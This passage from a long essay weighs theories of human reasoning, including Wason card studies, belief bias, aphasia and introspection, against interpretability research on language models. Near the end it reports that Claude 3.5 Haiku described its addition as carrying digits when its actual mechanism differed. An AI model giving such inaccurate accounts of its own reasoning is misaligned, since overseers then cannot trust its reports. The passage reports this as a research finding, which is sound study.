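| D | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

The best-known deontic rule comes from an experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox in 1982. They asked people to imagine being a police officer who has to make sure that anyone drinking beer is over 19. The four cards stood for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. According to Nautilus, 75 per cent of people correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

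The letter task and the police officer task may be different problems, even though both rules contain the word "if", so comparing them is not quite fair. People given the letters have to find out whether a rule is true, while the police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for someone breaking it. An everyday rule helps much less when people still have to find out whether it is true.

More recent results are similarly poor. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, required people to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. As a group, their participants did not do significantly better than that, even when some were offered a bonus. The slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, did beat chance, but only when the rule was realistic. Even among academic mathematicians,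 fewer than half solved the abstract version in earlier research that Lampinen and colleagues cite.

### Rules, models and probabilities

The psychologists Martin Braine and Lance Rips argued that people have a "mental logic", a set of formal rules they apply without having studied logic. Rips built a theorem prover called PSYCOP as a theory of how people reason, which makes it the most direct test of claim 3, that thinking is deduction over stored sentences.

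PSYCOP has a built-in rule for modus ponens, the step from "if there is a D, there is a 3" and "there is a D" to "there is a 3". It has no built-in rule for modus tollens, the step from the same conditional and "there is no 3" to "there is no D". To reach that conclusion, it has to suppose that there is a D, derive that there is a 3, and reject the supposition because of the contradiction. So when people see the D, they can immediately tell what should be on the back. To see why the 7 matters, they first have to think of supposing that there is a D on the back. Those who also choose the 3 may have taken the card rule to work in both directions.

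This explains the common mistakes well, but it does not explain the beer result, because PSYCOP's rules don't depend on what a sentence is about. A defender can reply that people bring extra premises to the problem. Most of us already know that a 16-year-old must not drink beer, and with that premise, modus ponens is enough to show that the 16-year-old needs checking. This reply is reasonable if the psychologist has separate evidence of which premises people bring, but without that evidence it can be adjusted to fit any result.

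Philip Johnson-Laird, one of Wason's students, proposed that people reason by imagining situations rather than by applying rules to sentences. In his theory of mental models, someone who hears the rule pictures a card with a D and a 3 and leaves the other possibilities vague, so they choose the D, or the D and the 3. They choose the 7 only if they also imagine a card that would break the rule. The drinking problem is easier because a teenager with a beer is easy to imagine.

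If Johnson-Laird is right, people can reach deductively valid conclusions without doing what a theorem prover does. A conclusion is valid if it is true in every situation that fits the premises, and a person can check this by looking for an exception. Claim 3 would then be wrong about the process but roughly right about the competence. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review of one of Dennett's books, Johnson-Laird described Dennett as perched precariously between those who deny that beliefs exist and those who hold that representations are real. Johnson-Laird's own models are representations, but they are more like scale models than sentences.

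The third explanation, which Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued for in 1994, is that people choose cards as a scientist chooses experiments, by asking which is likely to be most informative, rather than trying to do logic. Suppose someone thinks the rule is as likely to be true as false, that letters and numbers are unrelated if it is false, and that all 26 letters and ten digits are otherwise equally common. The D must have a 3 on its back if the rule is true, but has only a one in ten chance of it if the rule is false, so turning it over is very informative. The 7 has only a one in 26 chance of having a D on its back even if the rule is false, so the person will probably learn almost nothing from turning it over.

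We can measure this by the average amount by which each card would reduce the person's uncertainty, which is one bit at the start. Using Oaksford and Chater's method with these numbers gives:

| Card | Expected information |
|---|---|
| D | 0.76 bits |
| 3 | 0.09 bits |
| 7 | 0.02 bits |
| F | 0 bits |

This is also the order in which people prefer the cards. Turning over the 3 is sensible when testing a rule about the world, such as "all ravens are black", where ravens are rare and non-black things are common. The weakness of the explanation is that Wason asked about four particular cards, and nobody can be sure that the rule is true of those four without turning over the 7, however unlikely it is to have a D on the other side.

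There are many more theories. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises sixteen, including some on which people simply pick the cards that the rule mentions. Ragni and colleagues found a way to eliminate those on which people decide about each card separately. In one experiment with 351 people, 69 per cent chose the card corresponding to D, 49 per cent the 3, 26 per cent the 7 and 19 per cent the F. If these had been separate decisions, the share choosing D and 3 and nothing else would have been

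*0.69 × 0.49 × 0.74 × 0.81 = 0.20,*

or about 71 people. In fact 99 did. The researchers simulated the experiment 10,000 times with separate decisions, and the combinations were never as predictable as the real ones. The same was true on average across all three kinds of rule. People evidently decide on a set of cards together.

Ragni and colleagues also found that a version of the mental-model theory fitted the results better than its one remaining rival. This is weaker evidence, because Johnson-Laird was one of the three researchers and the model has three adjustable numbers to fit four percentages, only three of which can vary freely because the four add up to 100. The researchers set aside Oaksford and Chater's theory without refuting it, because it does not predict how often people will choose each combination.

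### When belief and logic disagree

The card problem is peculiar enough that people may misunderstand it. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard used a more familiar task, judging whether a conclusion follows. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap, and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be, though this conclusion is hard to believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, even though that is true, because the premises could still be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

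Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students problems of this kind, mostly hidden in short passages that read like newspaper articles. They told the students to treat everything in the passage as true. The table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of conclusion:

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
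|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid but believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

A perfect theorem prover would have accepted every valid conclusion (the first two rows) and no invalid ones. Someone who went only by belief would have accepted every believable conclusion (the first and third rows). The students fell in between. Validity made them much more likely to accept a conclusion that was hard to believe, but it made less difference when the conclusion was believable, and in the first experiment it made no difference to believable conclusions.

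The instructions for the third experiment stressed that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, but belief still had a large effect. The same person apparently goes by logic on one occasion and by belief on the next, so the students were not simply divided into those who were logical and those who went by belief. Each student judged two valid but unbelievable conclusions, and accepting the first hardly predicted accepting the second. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second.

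Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a believable conclusion without much checking and examine the argument only when they don't like its conclusion. All three theories can accommodate this. People with a mental logic might stop looking for a proof, and people who reason with models might stop looking for exceptions. On a probabilistic account, it is reasonable for people to let what they already know affect how far they trust a conclusion, though the students had been told not to. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* reports how long people spent inspecting the problems, and these times suggest that they notice the conflict between belief and logic and need extra time to resolve it.

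In the first experiment, the students gave the logical answer to only 27 per cent of the problems in which logic and belief conflicted. Someone who took the intentional stance and assumed perfect logic would have predicted their answers badly, and would have done better by assuming that people favour conclusions they already believe.

### Mistakes and the ability behind them

None of these mistakes proves that people lack an inner logic. Someone who knows how to multiply will still get some answers wrong when tired. Chomsky similarly distinguishes people's knowledge of grammar from what they say on a particular occasion, which also depends on memory and attention. A theorem prover can also fail if it runs out of time or starts from the wrong premises.

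Some evidence suggests that people have a reasoning ability that the usual card problem conceals. In a "repeated" version, people choose cards several times and see the other side after each choice. They start by choosing examples of the rule but then switch to cards that could refute it, as Khemlani (2018) reports in *50 years of the selection task*. They may have learned this during the experiment, but if so they learned it quickly. An eye-tracking study, *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, found that among cards people looked at for about the same length of time, they chose the logically relevant ones far more often, so attention alone does not explain their choices.

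People are also very good at some inferences. Lampinen and colleagues asked participants to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, and to say whether seas would be bigger or smaller than puddles. Nearly everyone chose "smaller", and the absurdity of the premise had no detectable effect. We would expect this if people have rules for a few simple steps and struggle when a problem requires many steps or an unusual one.

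If this defence counts every right answer as evidence for the inner logic and blames every wrong one on tiredness, no experiment could count against it. Rips avoided this problem by stating which inferences should be hard and why. His theory does well with abstract problems, where people have little to go on except the form of the sentences, but less well with problems about things people know, which are what we mostly think about. Claim 3 therefore looks wrong as a general account of thinking, but the experiments leave open whether people do some of their thinking by deduction with a small set of rules.

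### Reasoning after the loss of language

If people reason in the words they speak, someone who loses those words should lose the ability to reason. Severe aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, comes close to testing this. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported on three men who could no longer tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve both.

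Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logic more directly in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. Their two patients, G.S. (aged 50) and S.A. (aged 78), had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. Both did no better than chance, or barely better, on several grammar tests, and had great difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", in which either could plausibly have splashed the other.

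In one task, the patients saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to discover the rule. For example, 5, 7 might become 7, 5, 7. G.S. found 39 of 40 rules and S.A. found 19 of 25. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. G.S. also drew diagrams of some of the rules, including one for reversing the list. In a second task, the patients had to choose the missing piece of a geometrical pattern. G.S. got 26 out of 30 and S.A. got 25, both well above the average for their ages.

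The same researchers scanned the brains of 29 healthy adults, though not everyone did every task. They first located each person's language areas by comparing the response to sentences with the response to lists of invented words. Then they measured how much more those areas responded when a reasoning problem became harder:

| Comparison | Extra response in the language areas (per cent) |
|---|---|
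| Sentences, compared with invented words | 1.55 |
| Discovering a number rule, compared with applying it | 0.26 |
| Hard syllogisms, compared with easy ones | −0.04 |
| Hard patterns, compared with easy ones | 0.15 |

The easy syllogisms required only modus ponens, and the hard ones required modus tollens. Some used real words, and others used invented ones, as in "If the tep is ag". Harder deductions increased activity in certain frontal and parietal areas but not in the language areas, which were active during all the syllogisms because people had to read them. These frontal and parietal areas were different from the network that responds to mentally demanding tasks in general, which was active when people looked for number rules.

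Earlier brain scans had supported the same conclusion. *Functional neuroanatomy of deductive inference* (Monti, Osherson and colleagues) compared harder deductions with easier ones stated in equally complicated language. A later paper, *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference* (Monti, Parsons and Osherson, 2009), compared inferences that depend on words like "if" and "not" with inferences about who did what to whom. The two kinds of inference engaged some of the same brain areas, but each also engaged areas the other did not. Kean and colleagues think this comparison was hard to interpret because the language task also engaged areas that respond to effort of any kind.

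These results count against claim 5, that the thought we can put into words is the reasoning itself. They hardly weaken claims 2 and 3, because Fodor's language of thought was never supposed to be English. A brain that does deductions outside its language areas might still be using inner sentences, or it might be using mental models. Kean and colleagues say their experiments cannot settle which.

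Nobody has yet shown that a person with severe aphasia can do purely deductive problems. The patients could not do the syllogisms, which were in words, and the pattern task requires guessing as well as deduction. There were also only two patients, though people with such severe language loss and otherwise good health are rare. In larger groups, Juliana Baldo and her colleagues found that patients with worse aphasia tended to do worse at reasoning. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so language and reasoning can decline together without depending on each other. This is a good reply, because one person who reasons well without language is stronger evidence than many who have lost both abilities.

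Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research with Kean, had reviewed the wider evidence in 2024 with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. They concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought, nearly the opposite of Chomsky's view. Chomsky's defenders can answer that such experiments test outward language, and that I-language, which builds expressions before they have sound or order, might survive when a patient can no longer speak or understand. Piccinini also distinguishes the hypothesis that people think in I-language from the hypothesis that they think in a language learned from others.

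The reply is possible, but patients like S.A. have lost more than pronunciation. They cannot work out from a written sentence who splashed whom, which is the kind of understanding Chomsky's theory was meant to explain. If I-language is intact in such patients, it must be cut off from reading, writing, listening and speaking all at once. For the reply to be more than a way of saving the theory, someone would need to show that these patients can do a task that requires I-language but no outward language.

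The results also raise a question about Dennett's view that learning a language gives the brain new powers of reasoning. Kean and colleagues list him among those who have tied complex thought to language. But he could point out that both patients lost their language in their forties, after decades of using it. They may have kept reasoning skills they first gained through language, just as someone who learns to add with an abacus may later do sums without one. Kean and colleagues agree that their experiments do not show whether a person needs language to learn to reason.

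### What people can tell us about their own thinking

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

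In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named a brand of detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide, but they explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour closely resembled the guesses of outsiders. They concluded that we often explain ourselves by asking what would be a plausible reason for someone to do such a thing, which in Dennett's terms means taking the intentional stance towards ourselves.

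Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each shopper saw only one arrangement of the stockings. The effect of position appears only when we compare many shoppers, so it is unfair to expect any one of them to have noticed it. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position may have influenced the choice indirectly. If people look from left to right and the last pair they examine seems a little better, "it seemed better made" may be an accurate report of why they chose it.

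That criticism is harder to apply to a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch on at most about a quarter of these trials. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. These reasons did not cause the choice, even indirectly.

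Wason and Evans gave people a version of the card problem with the rule "if there is a D, there is not a 3". The correct choices in this version are the cards the rule mentions, D and 3. People chose them and explained that these cards could prove the rule false. Given the ordinary rule, the same people again chose the cards it mentioned, which was now a mistake, and explained that these could prove the rule true. They seemed to be justifying a choice they had already made.

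The explanations that Evans, Barston and Pollard recorded are more encouraging. In their second experiment, 48 students talked about the valid but unbelievable conclusions. Of the 29 who accepted the conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. This suggests that the students who mentioned the premises had used them, although some may have accepted the conclusion for another reason and looked for support in the premises afterwards. A third of the students thought aloud while they worked, which the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon considered more reliable than asking for reasons later. These students' remarks followed much the same pattern.

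The experiments suggest that people can often say what they were attending to, but are much worse at saying what caused them to draw one conclusion rather than another. This makes claim 5 unsafe, since people may produce a fluent chain of reasons after they have made the decision.

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist in Las Vegas, asks people to describe their experience rather than give reasons. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, and they note what was in their mind just before the beep. He then interviews them in detail. In a 2008 study with Christopher Heavey, 30 students each recorded ten such moments. About a quarter of the moments contained inner speech, and more contained inner pictures. The share with inner speech ranged from none to three quarters across students.

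About a fifth of the moments contained what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. For example, a woman was wondering whether a friend would come in his car or his pickup truck, but she was aware of no words and no picture of either. If such reports are accurate, a person can consciously think a specific thought with an "or" in it without putting it into words.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about their disagreement, doubted that even careful interviews make people's reports of their own experience reliable. The woman may have had words in mind and forgotten them before she could write them down. But the method does correct some general beliefs. People who are sure they think in words all the time sometimes find hardly any in their samples.

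In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan reported that people who say they have little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They were about as good as others at switching between tasks. This suggests that inner speech helps with some tasks, especially those that involve words, and that people have other ways of managing without it.

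### The dog at the crossroads

The ancient Stoic Chrysippus is supposed to have described a dog that was chasing an animal and reached a point where the road split into three paths. The dog sniffed at the first and second paths, found no scent, and ran down the third without sniffing. It seemed to have reasoned that the animal had taken one of the three paths and, since it had not taken the first two, must have taken the third. If dogs or babies really reason like this, they do so without spoken language.

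In a simple test, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows an animal that the other is empty. Many animals then choose the cup with the food, but they may just be avoiding the empty one. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used four cups, in two pairs, with a sticker hidden in each pair. If a child sees that one cup in the first pair is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. A child who only avoids the empty cup will pick among the other three at random and choose the certain one a third of the time. Mody and Carey reported in 2016 that three-year-olds did better than this, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

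A grey parrot called Griffin has since passed a version of the four-cup test, and so have some baboons. Younger children may fail either because they do not yet have an idea like "or", or because they cannot keep track of four cups.

Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and his colleagues tried to make the test easier by watching where infants looked. In a 2018 study, infants of 12 and 19 months saw two toys, such as a dinosaur and a flower, whose tops looked the same. The toys went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one up so that only its top was visible. When the dinosaur then appeared from behind the screen, the toy in the cup had to be the flower. If the cup turned out to hold another dinosaur, the infants looked longer, as infants tend to do when something surprises them. Their pupils also widened when they could first have worked out what was in the cup.

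Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take results like these as evidence for a language of thought, since they seem to show creatures that cannot speak reasoning along the lines of "A or B, not A, so B". But the infants did not need the words "or" and "not", even in an inner language. They knew there were two toys. If they kept a record of each and saw the dinosaur in one place, only the flower could be in the other. They could work this out with memory and attention, perhaps without using logic.

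The philosopher Michael Rescorla proposed another explanation for the dog, in which it keeps a mental map and adjusts how likely it thinks each place is. Suppose the dog starts with equal confidence in the three paths, and its nose misses a real scent one time in ten. After it finds nothing on the first two paths, the odds are

*0.1 : 0.1 : 1,*

so the third path has a probability of 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 per cent. That may be good enough for a dog in a hurry. The same kind of calculation favours the right cup in Mody and Carey's test, because its probability of holding a sticker is one and that of each cup in the other pair is a half.

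The two explanations predict different behavior. If a dog deduces the answer, the reliability of its nose should not affect what it does once it accepts its premises. A dog that works with probabilities should stop and sniff the third path when the scent is faint or when a wrong turn would have serious consequences. Most tests of reasoning by exclusion have not varied the reliability of the evidence or the consequences of a mistake, so passing them does not show which kind of reasoning an animal used.

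## Do language models reason with propositions?

A language model is a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody gives it a store of sentences or a set of inference rules, yet people talk to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude much as they talk to each other, and find it hard to describe these assistants without words like "thinks" and "wants". A psychologist who wants to know how a dog chose the third path can only watch the dog, but researchers can record every number inside a language model, change a few of them and run it again.

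### Predicting a chatbot

Suppose someone asks an assistant to choose a restaurant near the station for a friend who eats no meat. Almost anyone would predict that it won't choose a steakhouse. Predicting this from the design stance would require following many billions of multiplications, none of which is about meat. Claim 1, that an observer can predict behaviour from rational beliefs and desires, therefore holds for language models across a wide range of subjects. It also holds for requests that nobody has made before. This distinguishes the models from Block's machine, which only looks up replies.

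In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) asked ChatGPT which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead. It answered that they weigh the same, and added that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. Someone who credited it with that last belief would have predicted a different answer. Roitblat then searched the web and found 4,750 results for the familiar question about a pound of lead and a pound of feathers, but only one for his own version, which was too recent for the model to have learned from. Someone who knew how the network had learned could have predicted the mistake from the design stance. Current models answer the question easily.

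An apparent belief can also depend on the form of the question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When asked as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such an athlete. It would be odd to ask which answer the network believed, since a sentence with that opening usually ends with a sport, and a helpful assistant admits ignorance. The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan has suggested thinking of such a model as playing a role. An observer can then take the intentional stance towards the character, and expect the beliefs to change when the model plays a different one.

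Dennett thought people would take the intentional stance too readily. In a 2023 *Atlantic* essay, he warned that we are tempted to treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person, and that even experts can hardly resist. If the stance yields a good prediction about restaurants, that does not justify assuming that a language model is like a human adviser in other ways, such as remembering us or being embarrassed to be wrong.

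### What would count as a belief

Roitblat, one of the sceptics, argues that language models contain only statistical relations between words. He uses a distinction that the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew in 1948 between scientific terms that summarise observations and terms that name things that might explain them. Electrical resistance, for example, is defined as the voltage across a wire divided by the current through it, so it cannot explain the voltage, whereas electrons can. If "the model believes that Paris is in France" only summarises what the model tends to output, it does not explain the output either. Roitblat compares two people who pass the bar exam with identical answers, one who studied law and one who memorised the answers without learning any law.

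Dennett could accept much of this, since he never thought that a belief had to be a thing like an electron. Roitblat's argument is weaker where he says that we know the mechanism exactly because engineers designed it. They designed the network and the training task, but training produced the procedures the network uses to do the task. Similarly, a biologist who knows that natural selection favours ducklings that stay near their mothers still has to find out how a duckling does it.

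Other philosophers are more willing to talk about attitudes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Researchers can then set aside whether a model is conscious and ask the more practical question of what it represents as true and what it is trying to bring about.

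An active concept is easy to confuse with an attitude to a proposition. If the concept of an earthquake is active in a network, the network might be representing that an earthquake has happened, that one is likely, or that one would be desirable. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to build a "thought logger", which would list a system's attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could list every attitude, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. It would have to be limited to attitudes that are active or important.

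Chalmers groups Dennett with Quine and Davidson as philosophers who worked out a person's attitudes from behaviour, an approach that he thinks has gradually lost favour. He prefers a version by David Lewis, who asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a language model. A log of the model's attitudes would look rather like a theorem prover's memory. But Chalmers points out that the model need not have a language of thought, because the logger could write sentences about states that are not sentences themselves.

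Researchers then need to know which inner states to record in the log. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for calling a state of a language model a belief. The state should be accurate about things the model has had a chance to learn. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents a statement as true also represents its denial as false. It should work the same way across subjects, such as geography and cookery, and the model should use it to produce its output. These standards are stricter than Dennett's test of prediction, and are close to what Cummins wanted when he denied that a chess program believes it should get its queen out early.

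### Chomsky on language models

Chomsky objected to language models as theories of human language, regardless of what the models may believe. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that such programs can learn equally easily both the languages that people can learn and those that people cannot. If a network would have learned the nearest-verb rule for the question about eagles just as easily, its success with English does not explain why people follow a different rule.

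In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim that language models learn everything equally well by training small models on altered versions of English. In one version, a verb's ending appeared as a separate marker exactly four words later, so the rule depended on counting. In others, the words were scrambled. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than any of these versions, so the claim is wrong, at least for these models.

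Chomsky has a good reply, though. The models learned a fair amount of the counting rule, while on his theory children never consider such rules. Models also usually learn from far more text than a child hears. And a program can predict a speaker's sentences without containing anything like I-language, the particular system Chomsky wanted to explain. Similarly, a language model can show that a certain ability does not require a theorem prover, but not that people manage without one.

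### Reading and changing a network

A network's activations are the numbers that its units produce as it processes a text. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ*

The probe outputs "true" if the score is positive and "false" if it is negative. For example, if three units have weights of 1, 2 and −1, activations of 0.5, 2 and −1 give a score of 5.5, so the output is "true". Activations of 0.5, −1.5 and 1 give −3.5, so the output is "false". To train the probe, researchers look for weights that give the right answer as often as possible in cases where they already know it.

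Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues with a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. The researchers had trained it only on lists of moves and had given it no description of the board. By applying probes to its activations, they could still determine which squares held black tiles and which held white ones.

This is evidence that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Mud on a car carries information about where the car has been, but the car doesn't use it. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers can change the activations and let the network continue. In the invented example, they would replace 2 and −1 with −1.5 and 1. Li and colleagues changed the pattern for a black tile on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, and the network produced moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers thinks content depends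 on both information and use, so the two results together make a much better case for content than either does alone.

Researchers still choose the words that follow "that" when they describe what a model represents, and they may choose badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that simple probes of the Othello network did poorly at classifying tiles as black or white, but well at classifying them as "mine" or "my opponent's". The network predicts each player's moves in turn, and it apparently represents the same tile differently depending on whose turn it is. Describing Brutus's belief raises the same difficulty, because he saw a man on his left and did not know that it was Caesar.

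With language models, it is harder to be sure what a probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes did badly when the researchers added "not" to the statements, so they failed the standard of coherence. The probes were evidently detecting something that usually goes along with truth, such as how ordinary a sentence sounds. Researchers also need to know already which statements are true to train a probe, and there is no obvious way to train one to detect goals.

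Kevin Meng and colleagues instead intervened inside a model called GPT-J. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gave this answer, and restored the originals a few at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Restoring some of those in the middle layers had the largest effect. When the researchers altered the network there so that it answered "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

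A single change had spread to a related question, much as Tom's other beliefs changed when someone told him which pizza parlour he was in. But Chalmers notes that the altered belief was fragile, since the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that the places where restoring activations helped most were not reliably the best places to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the network stored the original fact.

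The failure with Rome was part of a wider pattern. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent. A theorem prover that stores Mother(Mary, Tom) can use it to answer either question. A model that stores the fact as a habit of continuing from one name to the other could easily answer one question and fail the second.

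Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained three probes to recover facts that a language model had just read in a short text. One probe found names, another found countries, and the third detected which name went with which country. Together, they could work out from the model's activations, for example, that Greg lived in Italy. Matching values in one part of the activations for Greg and Italy linked the two. The probes still recovered the correct facts in some cases where the researchers had led the model to give a wrong answer about the text.

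This has several of the properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues looked for in a language of thought. It has separate parts, and the network can pair the same name with different countries. Claim 2, that beliefs are stored as sentence-like items, therefore seems closer to the truth for what a model is currently reading than for what it learned in training. The evidence from object files in human vision supported a similar conclusion.

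### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million "features". Each feature is usually inactive and often corresponds to something people have a word for. They could then trace which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model answered, without having to choose a proposition to look for beforehand.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not just recalling an answer memorised from a similar sentence. A shortcut also led more directly from Dallas to Austin, and both routes contributed to the answer.

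They tested this explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

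A theorem prover could reach "Austin" from three clauses:

*Contains(Texas, Dallas)*

*Capital(Austin, Texas)*

*¬Contains(x, y) ∨ ¬Capital(z, x) ∨ Answer(z, y)*

If we replace x with Texas, y with Dallas and z with Austin, the resolution rule can remove the first two parts of the last clause, leaving Answer(Austin, Dallas). If we change Texas to California and Austin to Sacramento in the premises, the prover will output "Sacramento" too.

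The network differs from the prover in two ways. First, its features have strengths that add up, so a shortcut can support the same conclusion as the longer route, whereas a line in a proof is either there or not. Second, the network's "rule" seems to work best on familiar subject matter, whereas the letter x in the third clause accepts any place equally well. Some replacements for Texas, all of them places that are not American states, worked only when the researchers made the new features stronger than usual. In this respect the network is more like the people who found the rule about beer easier than the rule about letters.

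A medical example looks even less like deduction. The researchers described a woman in the thirtieth week of pregnancy with upper abdominal pain, a mild headache and high blood pressure, and asked what other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision. Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active although nobody had mentioned the condition. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits gallbladder or bile duct disease.

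Each symptom gave some support to one or both diagnoses, but together they implied neither. The diagnosis with more support determined the question. This is more like how the learner weighed two definitions of "wudsy" than how a theorem prover works.

These are also favourable cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Their suppression experiments pushed features well below zero, which may put a network in a condition it never reaches by itself. The change from Austin to Sacramento is hard to explain without an intermediate step about the US state, but it does not show how often models reason this way.

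### Adding without carrying

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One combined "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The model combined these results to answer 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it produced an explanation in which it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations resemble those that people write, which describe carrying. People also give plausible reasons that played no part in their decisions, but in this case the researchers could compare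 the explanation with a record of the mechanism.

Roitblat had taken the pattern of mistakes in such sums as a sign that models know nothing about addition. If they carried digits, they should not have got some right and others wrong as they did. He was right that they did not carry, but there are other ways to add. The feature for "a 6 and a 9" also became active when the model read a list of references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The first volume came out in 1960, so the model could predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is tacit know-how of the sort that Dennett had in mind with the pocket calculator, and it is surprisingly general, unlike a memorised sum.

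### What single units stand for

Lindsey and colleagues built their features because most researchers believed that the network's own units were too muddled to study. One unit in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, so each unit helps represent several unrelated concepts. In a 2023 study that rated how interpretable a small language model's units were, the typical unit scored 0 out of 14.

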